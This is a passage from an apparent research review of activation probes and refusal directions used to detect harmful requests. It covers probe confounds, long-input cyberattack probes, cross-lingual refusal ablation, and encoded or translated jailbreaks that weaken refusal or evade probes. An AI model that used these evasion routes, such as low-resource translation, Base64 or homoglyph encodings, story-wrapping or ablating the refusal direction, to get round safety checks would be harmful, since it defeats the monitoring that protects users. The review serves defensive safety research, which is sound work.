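Still, it is easy to see how a probe could miss information that is present. Training rewards a probe for separating two sets of examples, and any feature that separates them will do. Suppose that a model's activations consist of two numbers. The first represents harm and is +1 for harmful requests and −1 for benign ones. The second represents style and is +3 for questions and −3 for commands. In the training data, every harmful request happens to be a question and every benign one a command. The average activations are then (1, 3) and (−1, −3), and the difference in means points along (1, 3). Leaving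 out the scaling to length one, the probe's score is

score = harm + 3 × style

Harmful training requests score 1 + 9 = 10 and benign ones score −10, so the natural threshold is 0. The researcher then tests the probe on a new dataset that contains only commands. Harmful commands score 1 − 9 = −8, and benign commands score −1 − 9 = −10. The probe therefore labels every harmful command as benign, even though the first number still separates the two groups perfectly.

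Something like this may have happened in the experiment. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, whereas most requests in AdvBench are commands, like many of the benign instructions in Alpaca. A probe that had learned to associate questions with harm would miss most of AdvBench.

In this example, as with the invented JSON scores, the threshold fails but the ranking is still correct, because harmful commands score −8 and benign ones −10. In real activations, other variation might be large enough to hide such a small gap and make the ranking worse too. Wang and colleagues report accuracy at a threshold chosen on familiar data, but not whether the HarmBench and AdvBench requests still scored higher than the benign ones in Dolly. We therefore can't determine from their results how much of the collapse in accuracy comes from a misplaced threshold and how much from a worse ranking.

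### Changing the training data

If the probes fail because of accidental patterns in the training data, more varied data should help. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) tested this with about 105,000 prompts from 17 datasets, training each probe on 16 datasets and testing it on the one left out. With Llama-3.1-8B, the probe trained without AdvBench caught 90.8% of AdvBench requests. Wang and colleagues had trained probes on the same model with a single harmful dataset each, and those caught 15.2% and 41.7%.

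The improvement depends a lot on which datasets remain in training. AdvBench and HarmBench are similar, and training on either one helps the probe detect harmful requests in the other. When Fomin held out both at once, the combined detection rate on the two dropped from 71.1% to 44.6%. HarmBench was difficult in any case, and the probe caught 42.8% of its requests at the standard threshold of 0.5.

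Over all the datasets, the AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B was 0.996 when the probe was trained on other prompts from the same sources and 0.912 when it wasn't. Across the four models that Fomin compared, AUROC fell by 0.080 to 0.165. The probes therefore ranked prompts less accurately on new data, but still far better than chance. The best threshold was less stable. It varied from 0.01 to 0.73 across datasets with both harmful and harmless prompts, so any single value would have been badly wrong for some of them.

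To explain the drop in accuracy, Fomin examined how easily a prompt's source dataset can be identified from its activations. A classifier identified it 89% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. Eleven of the 17 datasets are entirely harmful or entirely benign, so a probe can classify their prompts correctly by recognising the source. But accuracy also fell by an average of 12.5 percentage points in five datasets with a real mixture of both classes.

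Seven standard remedies, such as giving small datasets more weight, changed accuracy by between −1.75 and +0.7 points. Removing the 16 directions that best identified the source raised detection of malicious instructions hidden in emails by 21 points but lowered detection of instructions hidden in tool outputs by 34 points. Removing random sets of 16 directions made almost no difference, so some directions seem to carry information about both the source and the threat. Removing a request's format from the activations while keeping its harmfulness may be difficult for the same reason.

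Fomin's "malicious" class includes requests for dangerous information, attempts to make a chatbot reveal a password, and emails written to hijack an assistant. These have little in common except that a developer wants to block them. A probe trained on one kind may fail on another because the two share no property it could detect, so the drop in AUROC probably exaggerates how poorly harmfulness itself transfers.

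A different approach is to make the wording uninformative from the start. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) did this for a related property, whether an interaction could have serious consequences. High stakes aren't the same as harmful intent, since a patient describing a medical emergency is also in a high-stakes situation. GPT-4o wrote the training examples in pairs, one high-stakes and one low-stakes, that were otherwise as similar as possible. The pairs varied in language, length, tone and type of text. McKenzie and colleagues also removed the examples with the most obvious giveaway words.

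Their probes on Llama-3.3-70B had an average AUROC of about 0.92 on six datasets unlike the training data, including medical notes, social media posts and conversations with tool use. They also tested a classifier based on word statistics on the same datasets, a comparison missing from the work of Wang and colleagues. Word counts classified 88.9% of the training data correctly, but the word-based classifier did far worse than the probes on the new datasets. So the probes had detected something that word frequencies don't capture.

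The probe still depended partly on wording. It classified a question about carrying a food delivery through emergency exit doors as high-stakes, but changed its classification when McKenzie and colleagues deleted the word "emergency". Its scores were also too low on most of the new datasets. With a threshold that allowed 1% false alarms, it caught only 43% of high-stakes cases, compared with 55% for the best language model used as a classifier. Adding just 32 labelled examples from the new setting improved the probe, and with more examples it outperformed Llama-3.3-70B itself when that model was prompted to classify the text.

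McKenzie and colleagues and Wang and colleagues used different concepts, test data and measures, so their numbers aren't directly comparable. The contrast still suggests that the collapse in the earlier experiment had more to do with the training data than with the models. Wang and colleagues' training data contained many easy cues that a probe could learn instead of harm, while McKenzie and colleagues removed as many such cues as they could from theirs.

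### Where a common signal can be read

Probe results depend on the choice of token as well as the choice of data. Fomin's main results come from the marker that closes the user's turn. Because this token is the same in every prompt, using it avoids the most direct form of the last-token confound. When Fomin moved the probe to the last prompt token, detection on HarmBench rose from 43% to 65%, but detection of hijacking emails fell from 71% to 29%. This would make sense if activations at the last prompt token mainly follow refusal, as Zhao and colleagues found. Chat models tend to refuse requests like those in HarmBench, but they often don't respond to a hijacking email with a refusal.

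Another option is to add text after the request and read the activations there. David and Fomin (2026) tested this at the security firm Zenity in *Prompted to Discriminate*. They used 13 benchmarks of chat-style inputs, nine of which contained malicious prompts, and again tested each probe on a dataset left out of its training. Because some datasets have only one class, they compared the malicious prompts in each dataset with the same pool of benign prompts.

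The added texts form a series in which each step adds one element. The first is an unrelated fact about the ocean. The next asks the model to read the message carefully, and later ones ask it to make a decision or to begin its answer by classifying the input. Some of the classifications, such as by length or grammar, are irrelevant to safety. One uses the labels A and B without defining them, and the last uses "malicious" and "benign". The table shows the change in average AUROC, in points, for four of these texts compared with no added text.

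| Added text | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated fact | −0.1 | +0.1 | +1.3 |
| Read the message carefully | −0.4 | +0.8 | +0.6 |
| Classify as A or B | +3.6 | +1.2 | +2.7 |
| Classify as malicious or benign | +3.8 | +0.6 | +3.2 |

The meaningless labels worked about as well as the meaningful ones. On HarmBench, Llama's AUROC rose from 0.81 without added text to 0.90 with the labels A and B and 0.91 with "malicious" and "benign". The 0.81 shows that the probe already ranked harmful requests above harmless ones fairly well, even on the hardest of the harmful datasets, although Fomin's similar probe on the same model had caught only 43% of HarmBench requests at the standard threshold.

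At a strict threshold of 1% false alarms, labels that named the real classes raised Llama's detection rate by about 20 percentage points on average, while the labels A and B lowered it by 8. The gap was smaller in Gemma and negligible in Qwen. David and Fomin are cautious about the size of this effect because detection at such a strict threshold varies a lot.

They conclude that the instruction to classify improves the ranking, whatever the classes are. That is a fair summary for Llama, although asking it to classify by length lowered the AUROC by 1.6 points. The conclusion is less convincing for probes that combine the activations of many tokens, because the unrelated fact also helped these probes in most cases.

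In a separate analysis that is the most relevant to a common harm signal, David and Fomin computed a difference-in-means direction from all but one source of attacks and used it to rank attacks from the remaining source against benign prompts. In Gemma, the AUROC was 0.74 without added text and about 0.93 with it. The average cosine between the directions for different sources rose from 0.18 without added text to 0.90 when the text asked for a classification. Llama and Qwen had AUROCs of 0.93 and 0.96 without added text, which left little room for improvement.

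David and Fomin describe this as the added text aligning scattered directions. But any added text raised Gemma's AUROC to about 0.93, even the fact about the ocean, so the instruction to classify can't be the main reason. The position where the probe reads seems a more likely explanation. The added text makes the last few dozen tokens before that position identical for every prompt, which should weaken the influence of each prompt's ending.

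The low starting value also depended on the type of readout. A linear probe trained on Gemma's activations, again without added text, had an average AUROC of about 0.92 on unseen datasets. The activations therefore already contained a linear signal that carried over between datasets, but the difference in means captured it poorly. Many studies of format use difference-in-means directions, and a low transfer score in such a study may have the same cause.

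A shared harm signal may be easier to find a little after the request than at its last token. A study of format could add the same neutral text to the chat, JSON and tool-call versions of a request and read the activations at the end of that text, where a closing bracket in the request would matter less. David and Fomin call the extension of this approach to tool calls, tables and code a conjecture, so it can't be assumed to work.

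In their design, the model processes the added text on a separate branch, which the system discards before the model answers the user. The signal on that branch shows what the model can infer about a request, but the answer never depends on it. A model could have an excellent harm signal after the added text and still answer a JSON request using a much weaker one.

### When the request is a small part of a long input

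McKenzie and colleagues found that probes on the last token alone consistently did poorly, and that the best probes combined information from every token. Combining tokens this way creates a difficulty when the input is long, which Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) encountered in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* while developing probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Google has since deployed probes based on this work in Gemini.

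The simplest probe of this kind scores each token and takes the average. If x₁ to xₙ are the activations for the n tokens of an input and w is the probe's direction, the score is

score = (w · x₁ + w · x₂ + … + w · xₙ) / n

Suppose each of the 50 tokens in a harmful request scores 5, and each token of ordinary program code scores −1. The request alone averages 5. If a user places it in a million tokens of code, the average is −0.9997, almost the same as for the code alone, even though the request's tokens still score 5.

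Kramár and colleagues tested this by inserting harmful requests into very long inputs made of public code. They trained most of the probes only on short inputs. The attention-weighted probe in the table takes a weighted average across tokens and learns which tokens should count most. The rolling version calculates this average for every stretch of ten tokens and takes the highest.

| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long benign inputs |
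|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention-weighted average | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0% |
| Highest rolling average | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention-weighted, also trained on long inputs | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

The rolling probe had seen no long inputs in training and still caught 97% of the long attacks. The activations must therefore still have contained information about the harmful request, even among hundreds of thousands of tokens of code, and the first two probes failed because of how they combined the scores. Someone who had tested only the plain average might have wrongly concluded that Gemini no longer represents harm in long inputs.

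Relying on the highest score can cause false alarms, because a longer input has more chances to produce a high score by accident. One probe that used only the highest-scoring token missed none of the long attacks but flagged 44% of the long benign inputs. Training on long inputs avoided both problems but took 22 times the resources.

The plain average missed 70% of attacks wrapped in known jailbreaks, and the rolling probe reduced this to 2.4%. But the rolling probe still missed 26% of attacks that developed gradually over a conversation and 42% of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as part of a story. Its ten-token window may be too short for these cases, where no single phrase needs to look harmful. The training data also included only 41 attacks spread over several turns.

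When Kramár and colleagues instead prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify the same inputs, it missed 14% of the gradual attacks and 21% of the stories. The probes use that model's activations, so the model can evidently detect at least some of the attacks that the probes miss. Kramár and colleagues then combined the two methods, using the probe for clear cases and the prompted model for the uncertain 8%. The combination had a lower estimated error than either method alone, although the margins of uncertainty were wide.

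## Requests in other languages

Translating a request replaces almost every token, including the last one, but leaves the meaning largely intact. Of all the changes of format, translation has the strongest evidence for a shared direction. Much of that evidence comes from PolyRefuse, a dataset that Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) built for *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*. (This is a different team from the one behind *False Sense of Security*.)

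They used Google Translate to translate the English prompts that Arditi and colleagues had used into 13 other languages. The test set has 572 harmful prompts per language. They translated the models' answers back into English and used a classifier, WildGuard, to judge whether each model had complied. The table shows how often the models complied in six of the 14 languages.

| Language | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
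|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9% | 9.6% | 0.4% |
| German | 3.5% | 13.5% | 1.4% |
| Chinese | 11.9% | 14.9% | 3.1% |
| Thai | 10.0% | 21.0% | 4.5% |
| Korean | 29.2% | 23.4% | 7.9% |
| Yoruba | 82.9% | 74.0% | 56.6% |

Researchers can read activations only in open models, and the ones studied are small models from 2024. Translating a harmful request, with no other changes, is less likely to get a harmful answer from newer models. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026) tested this in four languages with little training text, and only a DeepSeek model gave harmful answers more than 10% of the time (17.4% in isiZulu and 13.0% in Kiswahili). These figures count answers unrelated to the request as not harmful, so some of the improvement may come from models that misunderstood the request.

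### Ablating one language's direction in another

Wang and colleagues computed a refusal direction from English prompts and ablated it while the models answered prompts in the other languages. Compliance rose substantially in every language and every model. They then ablated directions computed from German, Chinese and Thai prompts, and each raised compliance to around 90% or more in nearly all the other languages. Adding the English direction reduced compliance. In Gemma, compliance fell to zero in most languages and from 58% to 28% in Yoruba.

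German, Chinese and Thai have different scripts and almost no vocabulary in common, so a direction tied to particular words couldn't have transferred like this. These models evidently refuse in much the same way in all the languages where they refuse reliably. Directions computed from prompts in Yoruba, where the models refuse less reliably, transferred poorly.

The experiment provides less evidence about the model's recognition of harm. For each language, Wang and colleagues kept only the harmful prompts that the model was inclined to refuse, so harm and refusal coincide in their data, as they did in Arditi and colleagues' data. The filter also removes the harmful prompts that the model was not inclined to refuse, which are the most interesting ones. Wang and colleagues describe their analysis as "downstream" of the step where the model identifies harm.

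Two later studies, *Who Transfers Safety?* (2026) and *Safety Kernel* (2026), search for individual safety-related neurons separately in each language and find some that are shared across languages. In *Safety Kernel*, suppressing the shared neurons weakened refusal in several languages.

### Parallel directions with weaker separation

Translated requests can get through even if one direction controls refusal in all these languages. Wang and colleagues' explanation is that the directions for different languages are nearly parallel, but harmful and harmless prompts lie closer together than they do in English. A harmful request in Korean may therefore not be far enough along the refusal direction to cause a refusal. Consistent with this, the harmful prompts that got through lay between the refused prompts and the harmless ones. When Wang and colleagues subtracted the average difference between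 the prompts that got through and the refused ones, the models refused at least 75% of the prompts that had got through in each of six languages.

They measured separation with the silhouette score. For each prompt, let a be its average distance to prompts in its own group and b its average distance to prompts in the other group. The score is

silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

averaged over all prompts. It is close to 1 for two tight groups that are far apart and close to 0 for groups that overlap. In Llama, the score was 0.496 for English, 0.227 for Chinese and 0.218 for German.

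Yoruba doesn't fit this account. Its silhouette score in Llama was 0.317, so by this measure harmful and harmless prompts were better separated than in German, yet Llama complied with 82.9% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5% in German. Wang and colleagues suggest that the Yoruba groups are compact but still poorly separated. That may be true, but then the silhouette score doesn't measure the separation that their explanation depends on.

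A low silhouette score also doesn't show that harm is hard to read from the activations. Suppose the activations vary along 100 directions with a spread of 1 in each, and the centres of the harmful and harmless groups are 6 apart. Two prompts are typically √200, or about 14.1, apart if they come from the same group, and √(200 + 36), or about 15.4, apart if they come from different groups. The silhouette score is about 0.08, because most of the distance between prompts comes from the 99 directions that don't separate the groups. But a linear probe along the line between the centres would have an AUROC of almost exactly 1.0.

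### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

Yoruba is the only language in PolyRefuse for which training data is clearly scarce. To find out whether Yoruba is typical of such languages, Ivanova translated the dataset into Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik and repeated the experiments on Qwen2.5-14B (*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, 2026). The model complied with 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 61.5% in Yoruba, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik.

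With compliance already near 90%, ablation can't raise it much further. Ivanova therefore divides the change by the room that was left:

effect = (c_post − c_base) / (1 − c_base)

where c_base and c_post are the compliance rates before and after ablation. An effect of 1 means that ablation removed every remaining refusal. When Ivanova ablated the Bashkir direction on Bashkir prompts, compliance went from 0.879 to 0.722, which gives

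(0.722 − 0.879) / (1 − 0.879) = −0.157 / 0.121 ≈ −1.30

Removing the model's supposed refusal direction made it refuse more often. Removing the English direction instead raised compliance on the same prompts to 0.977, an effect of 0.81. The table gives the effects for all 16 combinations.

| Source of the direction | English prompts | Belarusian prompts | Bashkir prompts | Tajik prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
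| English | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Belarusian | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.13 | 0.56 |
| Bashkir | 0.01 | 0.25 | −1.30 | −0.91 |
| Tajik | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.00 |

Ivanova concludes that the Bashkir and Tajik directions don't reliably affect refusal in any language, including their own. This is slightly too strong, since the Tajik direction removed 63% of the refusals in Belarusian. The measure also magnifies small changes near the ceiling, and the −1.30 corresponds to a fall of 16 percentage points. Still, neither direction works in its own language, and the English direction works in both. So the few refusals that remain in Bashkir and Tajik seem to depend on the same direction as refusals in English, but that direction is hard to find from Bashkir or Tajik prompts. One possible reason is that the filter keeps only prompts the model is inclined to refuse, and there can't be many of those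 in a language where it complies 90% of the time.

The silhouette scores were 0.356 for English, 0.169 for Belarusian, 0.085 for Yoruba, 0.065 for Tajik and 0.046 for Bashkir, which is close to the order of the compliance rates. At layer 30, where Ivanova extracted the English direction, the cosine similarity between the Bashkir and English directions was about −0.01. The similarity peaked at layers 35 to 40 for Bashkir and at layers 20 to 25 for Tajik, so a comparison at a single layer can miss a signal that the model forms earlier or later in one language than in another.

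These results come from one model and from machine translations. Ivanova checked the translations by hand, relying on knowledge of Russian and some background in Turkish and Persian, and describes the check as weakest for Bashkir. If a translation lost the harmful meaning, an answer to it would be wrongly counted as a safety failure.

### Reading harm where refusal fails

Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) state their conclusion in their title, *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*. They extended PolyRefuse to 23 languages and tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in ten high-resource languages and 43.9% in six low-resource ones. The models seldom refused harmless requests in either group, although Qwen refused 39.8% of harmless requests in Yoruba, nearly the same share as of harmful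 ones.

Aziz and colleagues computed one harm direction from all ten high-resource languages and used it to score prompts in the other languages. AUROC was above 0.85 for most languages, including several in which the model refused less than a quarter of harmful requests. Harmful prompts in low-resource languages scored lower, though, so a threshold chosen on high-resource languages was often badly placed. One or two labelled examples of each class in the new language often improved the threshold. Adding the harm direction restored many refusals, but low-resource languages needed a larger amount.

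A weaker harm signal can't explain every failure to refuse. For Amharic in Qwen, Aziz and colleagues built a classifier from the high-resource harm directions and 64 Amharic examples, and it labelled 83.6% of harmful requests as harmful. They then added the harm direction to the activations for those requests. For 52.1% of all the harmful requests, they added the direction and the model still didn't refuse. The model may have no reliable way to refuse in Amharic, even when its activations clearly indicate harm.

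Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, reach a similar conclusion about Sarvam-30B, a model built for English and the major Indian languages. They paired each harmful prompt with a benign twin and computed a harm direction for English and for five Indian languages. At layer 11 of 19, the English direction had an average cosine of 0.90 with the Indian ones, which had a cosine of 0.95 with each other. Before scaling to length one, the difference between the harmful and benign means had a length of 37.4 in English and 22 to 25 in the Indian languages. Wang and colleagues describe the same pattern of parallel directions with less distance between harmful and benign prompts. Kompella and Mahajan conclude that the model detects harm in the Indian languages too, though their probes were about 7 percentage points more accurate in English.

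The language of a prompt is also hardest to identify at layer 11, where a classifier was right 40% of the time, compared with 99.6% at layer 1 and 96% at the last layer. In *When Safety Speaks a Language*, Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026) studied three other models using sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into separate features. Languages shared the most safety features in the middle layers, but safety features predicted harmful responses best in the late layers. In Llama and Qwen, the late-layer safety features were entangled with features for the language itself, while in Gemma the two were largely separate. A model could therefore represent harm similarly across languages in its middle layers and still respond differently to harmful requests depending on the language.

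### Benign prompts that look harmful

PolyRefuse takes its harmful requests from attack benchmarks and its harmless ones from Alpaca. These sources also differ in style and topic, and the differences remain after translation. A probe that relied on them would transfer very well between languages, and directions that partly represented them would look parallel. This objection applies fully to the AUROC values of Aziz and colleagues. It applies less to the ablation results, because ablating a direction that only tracked style wouldn't remove refusals.

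To test how much this matters, Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, trained probes on English prompts only and applied them to nine other languages. One dataset combined AdvBench with Alpaca, and the other was XSTest, whose harmful and harmless questions have similar wording. (The paper at one point describes the harmful half of XSTest as safe too, which appears to be a mistake.) The table shows the probes' AUROC on Qwen2.5-7B for five of the languages.

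| Language | AdvBench and Alpaca | XSTest |
|---|---|---|
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 |

Results for a second model, Aya-Expanse-8B, were similar. Poor translation doesn't seem to be the main cause of the drop in AUROC, because the Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese translations had similar quality scores, but AUROC fell by 0.208 in Telugu, 0.039 in Arabic and 0.019 in Vietnamese. The way the model splits words could also be a cause. Qwen uses about eight tokens in Telugu for each English word, which might dilute the signal. But it uses more than five in both Hindi and Amharic, and AUROC fell far less in Hindi than in Amharic. Nine languages are too few to separate these possible causes.

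These results seriously weaken the case that the harm signal stays intact in low-resource languages, but they don't show that it is missing. A probe trained only on English can fail when the signal is present but encoded differently. Balani and Panda also take their measurements at the last prompt token, where a low score may mean only that the model doesn't refuse.

Training a separate probe in each language avoids the first problem. Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026), in *Minionese*, did this for 18 languages, using 385 harmful prompts and benign twins with the same sentence structure. The probes' AUROC was at least 0.85 for high-resource and middle-resource languages, including Hindi and Swahili, even where the models often complied. For Yoruba and Zulu, it fell to near chance in the late layers. They infer that models fail in two ways. In the first, the model represents harm too weakly to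 trigger a refusal, and in the second, the harm signal itself collapses. The evidence for the first is weaker, because the twins still differ in their harmful words, and a probe could detect those words rather than the harm of the whole request.

Ifebi and colleagues also found harm representations to be much less parallel across languages than Kompella and Mahajan did. The angle to English was 40 to 65 degrees for the other high-resource languages (a cosine of 0.77 to 0.42) and close to 90 degrees for the lowest-resource ones. They compared the weights of trained probes, though, which can vary a lot from sample to sample when there are far more dimensions than prompts. Without repeated estimates in English to show how much probes for the same language differ, it is unclear how much of the 40 to 65 degrees is noise.

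Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest evidence against a universal direction in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*. They studied Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, and native speakers corrected the translations and wrote versions that fit local culture. They measured how much of the English difference in means was present in each language's difference. This share was under 10% for nearly every combination of language and model, and often negative. The exception was Swahili in Llama, which retained 27% with a cosine of 0.46. The retained share is the cosine multiplied by the ratio of the two lengths, so the Swahili difference was about 0.59 times as long as the English one. That ratio is close to the one for the Indian languages in Sarvam-30B, so most of the extra loss in Swahili comes from the angle between its difference and the English one.

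Sarvam's developers built it for Indian languages, whereas the models that Oppong and colleagues tested handle most of these African languages badly. This suggests that harm directions become parallel as a model learns a language well, and that both the angle and the distance get worse in the least familiar languages.

### Poor understanding or a missing harm signal

Weak separation could mean that the model doesn't understand the language well enough to tell what the user wants. Or the model may understand the request but have learned to associate harm mainly with English and similar languages. Training on more text in the language should help in the first case, and safety training in the language should help in the second.

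There is evidence that models understand some harmful requests in other languages but fail to understand others. Native speakers who read the outputs in the study by Oppong and colleagues found a case where Mistral complied with a harmful request in fluent, grammatical Swahili, so it must have understood the request. In other cases, models copied the prompt, drifted into unrelated languages or produced corrupted Amharic script. A harm signal can't be expected to work properly in a model that can barely read the request.

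A model can score near chance on a general knowledge test in a language and still understand requests in that language well enough to tell harmful ones from harmless ones. Aziz and colleagues report that Gemma answered 28.9% of multiple-choice knowledge questions correctly in Swahili, when guessing would give 25%. Yet the same model refused 86.2% of harmful Swahili requests and only 1.0% of harmless ones.

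A better test would measure understanding and harm on the same requests. The researcher would ask the model to translate each request into English, have a native speaker mark the translations, and keep only the requests that the model translated correctly. The researcher would then compute the AUROC for harm on these requests, using benign prompts that look harmful and a probe trained in that language. If the AUROC rose to the English level, that would suggest poor understanding was the cause, while a persistently low AUROC would suggest a missing harm signal.

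This test's weakness is that a model might work out a request's meaning when asked to translate it but not when only reading it. A second probe could check for this by using the same activations to read a property unrelated to safety, such as whether a request is about a person or a machine, with pairs of prompts that are equally similar in wording. If both probes get worse by the same amount, the model is representing the whole request poorly. If only the harm probe gets worse, the problem is specific to harm. None of these studies ran either test. The outputs that native speakers examined suggest that poor understanding is the more likely explanation for Amharic, and a weak or unused harm signal for Swahili.

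## Requests in encoded characters

Unlike translation, an encoding keeps a request's words and changes only the characters that spell them. Some encodings swap letters for similar-looking ones from another alphabet. Ciphers replace or rearrange letters according to a rule. Base64, which computers use to send files as text, turns a sentence into a random-looking string of letters and digits. A language model can sometimes read such text directly because its pretraining data included enough examples.

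In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) gave the best-known explanation of why encoded requests can get past refusal. Pretraining covers many more kinds of text than safety training, so a model can learn to understand inputs that its safety training never covered. They called this mismatched generalisation. GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 both answered harmful requests written in Base64. Wei and colleagues inferred that the models had learned to read Base64 in pretraining and that their safety training probably contained nothing like it. They also warned that, unless safety training expands too, larger models could be more vulnerable because they learn to read more encodings.

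This explanation doesn't settle whether the model recognises the harm, and Wei and colleagues couldn't check because they had access only to the models' answers. Mismatched generalisation also doesn't predict two results of later tests on small open models, in which many models couldn't read the encoded request and some refused it whether or not it was harmful.

### Models that cannot read the request

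*Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (Maddula, 2026) tested five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters on 300 harmful requests, each in plain text and in six altered forms. A judge model sorted the answers by whether the model had complied, responded safely or misunderstood the request. When the requests were in Base64, harmful compliance fell from 22.9% to 0.1%, but the models misunderstood the request in 65.6% of cases. Mistral 7B, for example, answered a request about ransomware with the opening lines of *Hamlet*. A benchmark that counted only harmful answers would show the drop in compliance as a large improvement in safety.

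The models gave 343 harmful answers to the plain requests. When those requests were encoded in Base64, the judge labelled 299 of the new answers as misunderstandings and only 34 as safe responses. The judge labelled answers as misunderstandings more often than a human annotator did, so the true share of misunderstandings may be lower. Because Maddula included no benign requests, it is unclear whether the models misread harmful requests more often than other text in the same encoding.

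Models of this size often can't read encoded text. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B couldn't decode Base64, and that none of the models tested could decode ROT13, a simple letter-substitution cipher. If a model can't read a request, its answer provides no evidence about whether it recognises harm in that format.

### Refusing harmless requests as well

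Zhang and colleagues avoided both gaps in this evidence by checking that the models could read the encoding and by encoding benign requests too. They tested four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on JailbreakBench's 100 harmful requests and 100 benign requests on matching topics. Their main encoding replaces some Latin letters with Cyrillic letters that look the same. As in typical attack benchmarks, they put each request in a short template that names the encoding.

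In plain text, Llama-3.1-8B refused 92% of harmful requests and 10% of benign ones, so its harm gap (the first rate minus the second) was 0.82. When the requests were encoded, it refused 99% of both, and the gap was 0.00. The table gives the results for all four models.

| Model | Harmful refused: plain | Harmful refused: encoded | Benign refused: plain | Benign refused: encoded | Harm gap: plain | Harm gap: encoded |
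|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| Tülu-3-8B | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.16 | 0.48 | 0.79 | 0.45 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.38 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.28 |

Under the encoding, Llama's refusals no longer depend on whether a request is harmful. A benchmark with only harmful requests would still rate it as slightly safer, since its refusal rate on them rises from 0.92 to 0.99. The format alone can raise refusal rates, so a high refusal rate on encoded requests isn't evidence that a model recognises harm in every format. Such a benchmark would also make the four models look nearly alike, with refusal rates between 0.91 and 0.99, although their refusal rates on benign requests range from 0.30 to 0.99.

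A failure to decode the requests can't explain Llama's result. When Zhang and colleagues asked the models to decode and restate the requests, each model succeeded on between 88% and 98% of the harmful ones. Three of the models, including Llama, decoded benign requests about as well as harmful ones. Tülu decoded 78% of the benign requests and 88% of the harmful ones, but that difference is too small to account for its harm gap.

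However, the judge also counted an answer as a refusal if it only repeated the request or had nothing to do with it. When two other models labelled a sample of the answers counted as refusals, one put 63% of them in these two categories and the other put 49%. Leaving out the answers that repeated the request barely changed the harm gaps for the Cyrillic encoding, but irrelevant answers still count as refusals. The models may therefore be failing to engage with encoded text more often than they are declining to help.

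The size of the loss also depends on the encoding. A second encoding uses the bold letters that Unicode provides for mathematics. With it, Llama refused 59% of harmful requests and 41% of benign ones, a harm gap of 0.18. Qwen refused 86% and 9%, a gap of 0.77, which is close to its result in plain text. Judged only by its refusals of harmful requests, Llama would look much safer with Cyrillic letters than with bold ones, even though its refusals depend on harm only with the bold ones. Mistral couldn't read the bold letters and refused everything, so its harm gap there is meaningless.

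Zhang and colleagues examined seven encodings, and only these two passed their checks on more than one model. The checks also discarded encodings somewhat more often when their harm gaps were larger, which may make the loss look more general than it is.

### Separating the template from the characters

The encoded version differs from plain text in two ways, since it has both changed characters and a template around them. To find out which matters, Zhang and colleagues added a third condition with the template around ordinary, unencoded text. The loss in harm gap then splits into two parts:

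total loss = (gap_plain − gap_template) + (gap_template − gap_encoded)

The first part is the effect of the template, and the second is the effect of the changed characters. These results come from a separate run, so they differ slightly from the earlier ones.

| Model | Plain gap | Template gap | Encoded gap | Loss from template | Loss from characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.83 | 0.16 | −0.01 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
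| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| Tülu-3-8B | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.27 | −0.12 | 0.21 |

The same attack reduces the harm gap in both Llama and Qwen, but for different reasons. Most of Llama's loss comes from the template. With the template around readable English, Llama refused 83% of benign requests, compared with 10% without it. In Qwen, the template made almost no difference, and the encoded characters caused the loss.

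The formula separates the two effects only approximately. The template describes the request as encoded, which is false when the text is plain English, and a model might react to the mismatch. There is also no condition with encoded characters and no template, so the formula counts any effect that needs both changes as an effect of the characters. Even so, the third condition is the better baseline for a study of activations, because comparing against plain text with no template would mix the effects of the template and the encoding.

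### The effect of post-training

Ordinary post-training could restore the harm gap for encoded requests. Tülu 3 makes this testable because its developers released a checkpoint after each of three post-training stages: fine-tuning on example answers, training on preferences between pairs of answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. All three checkpoints come from the same base model.

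The harm gap in plain text rose from 0.55 after the first stage to 0.80 after the last, and with Cyrillic letters it rose from 0.20 to 0.46. The difference between the two formats was 0.35 after the first stage, 0.50 after the second and 0.34 after the third. Post-training therefore improved the encoded case by about as much as the plain one, and the encoded case's shortfall was almost unchanged by the end.

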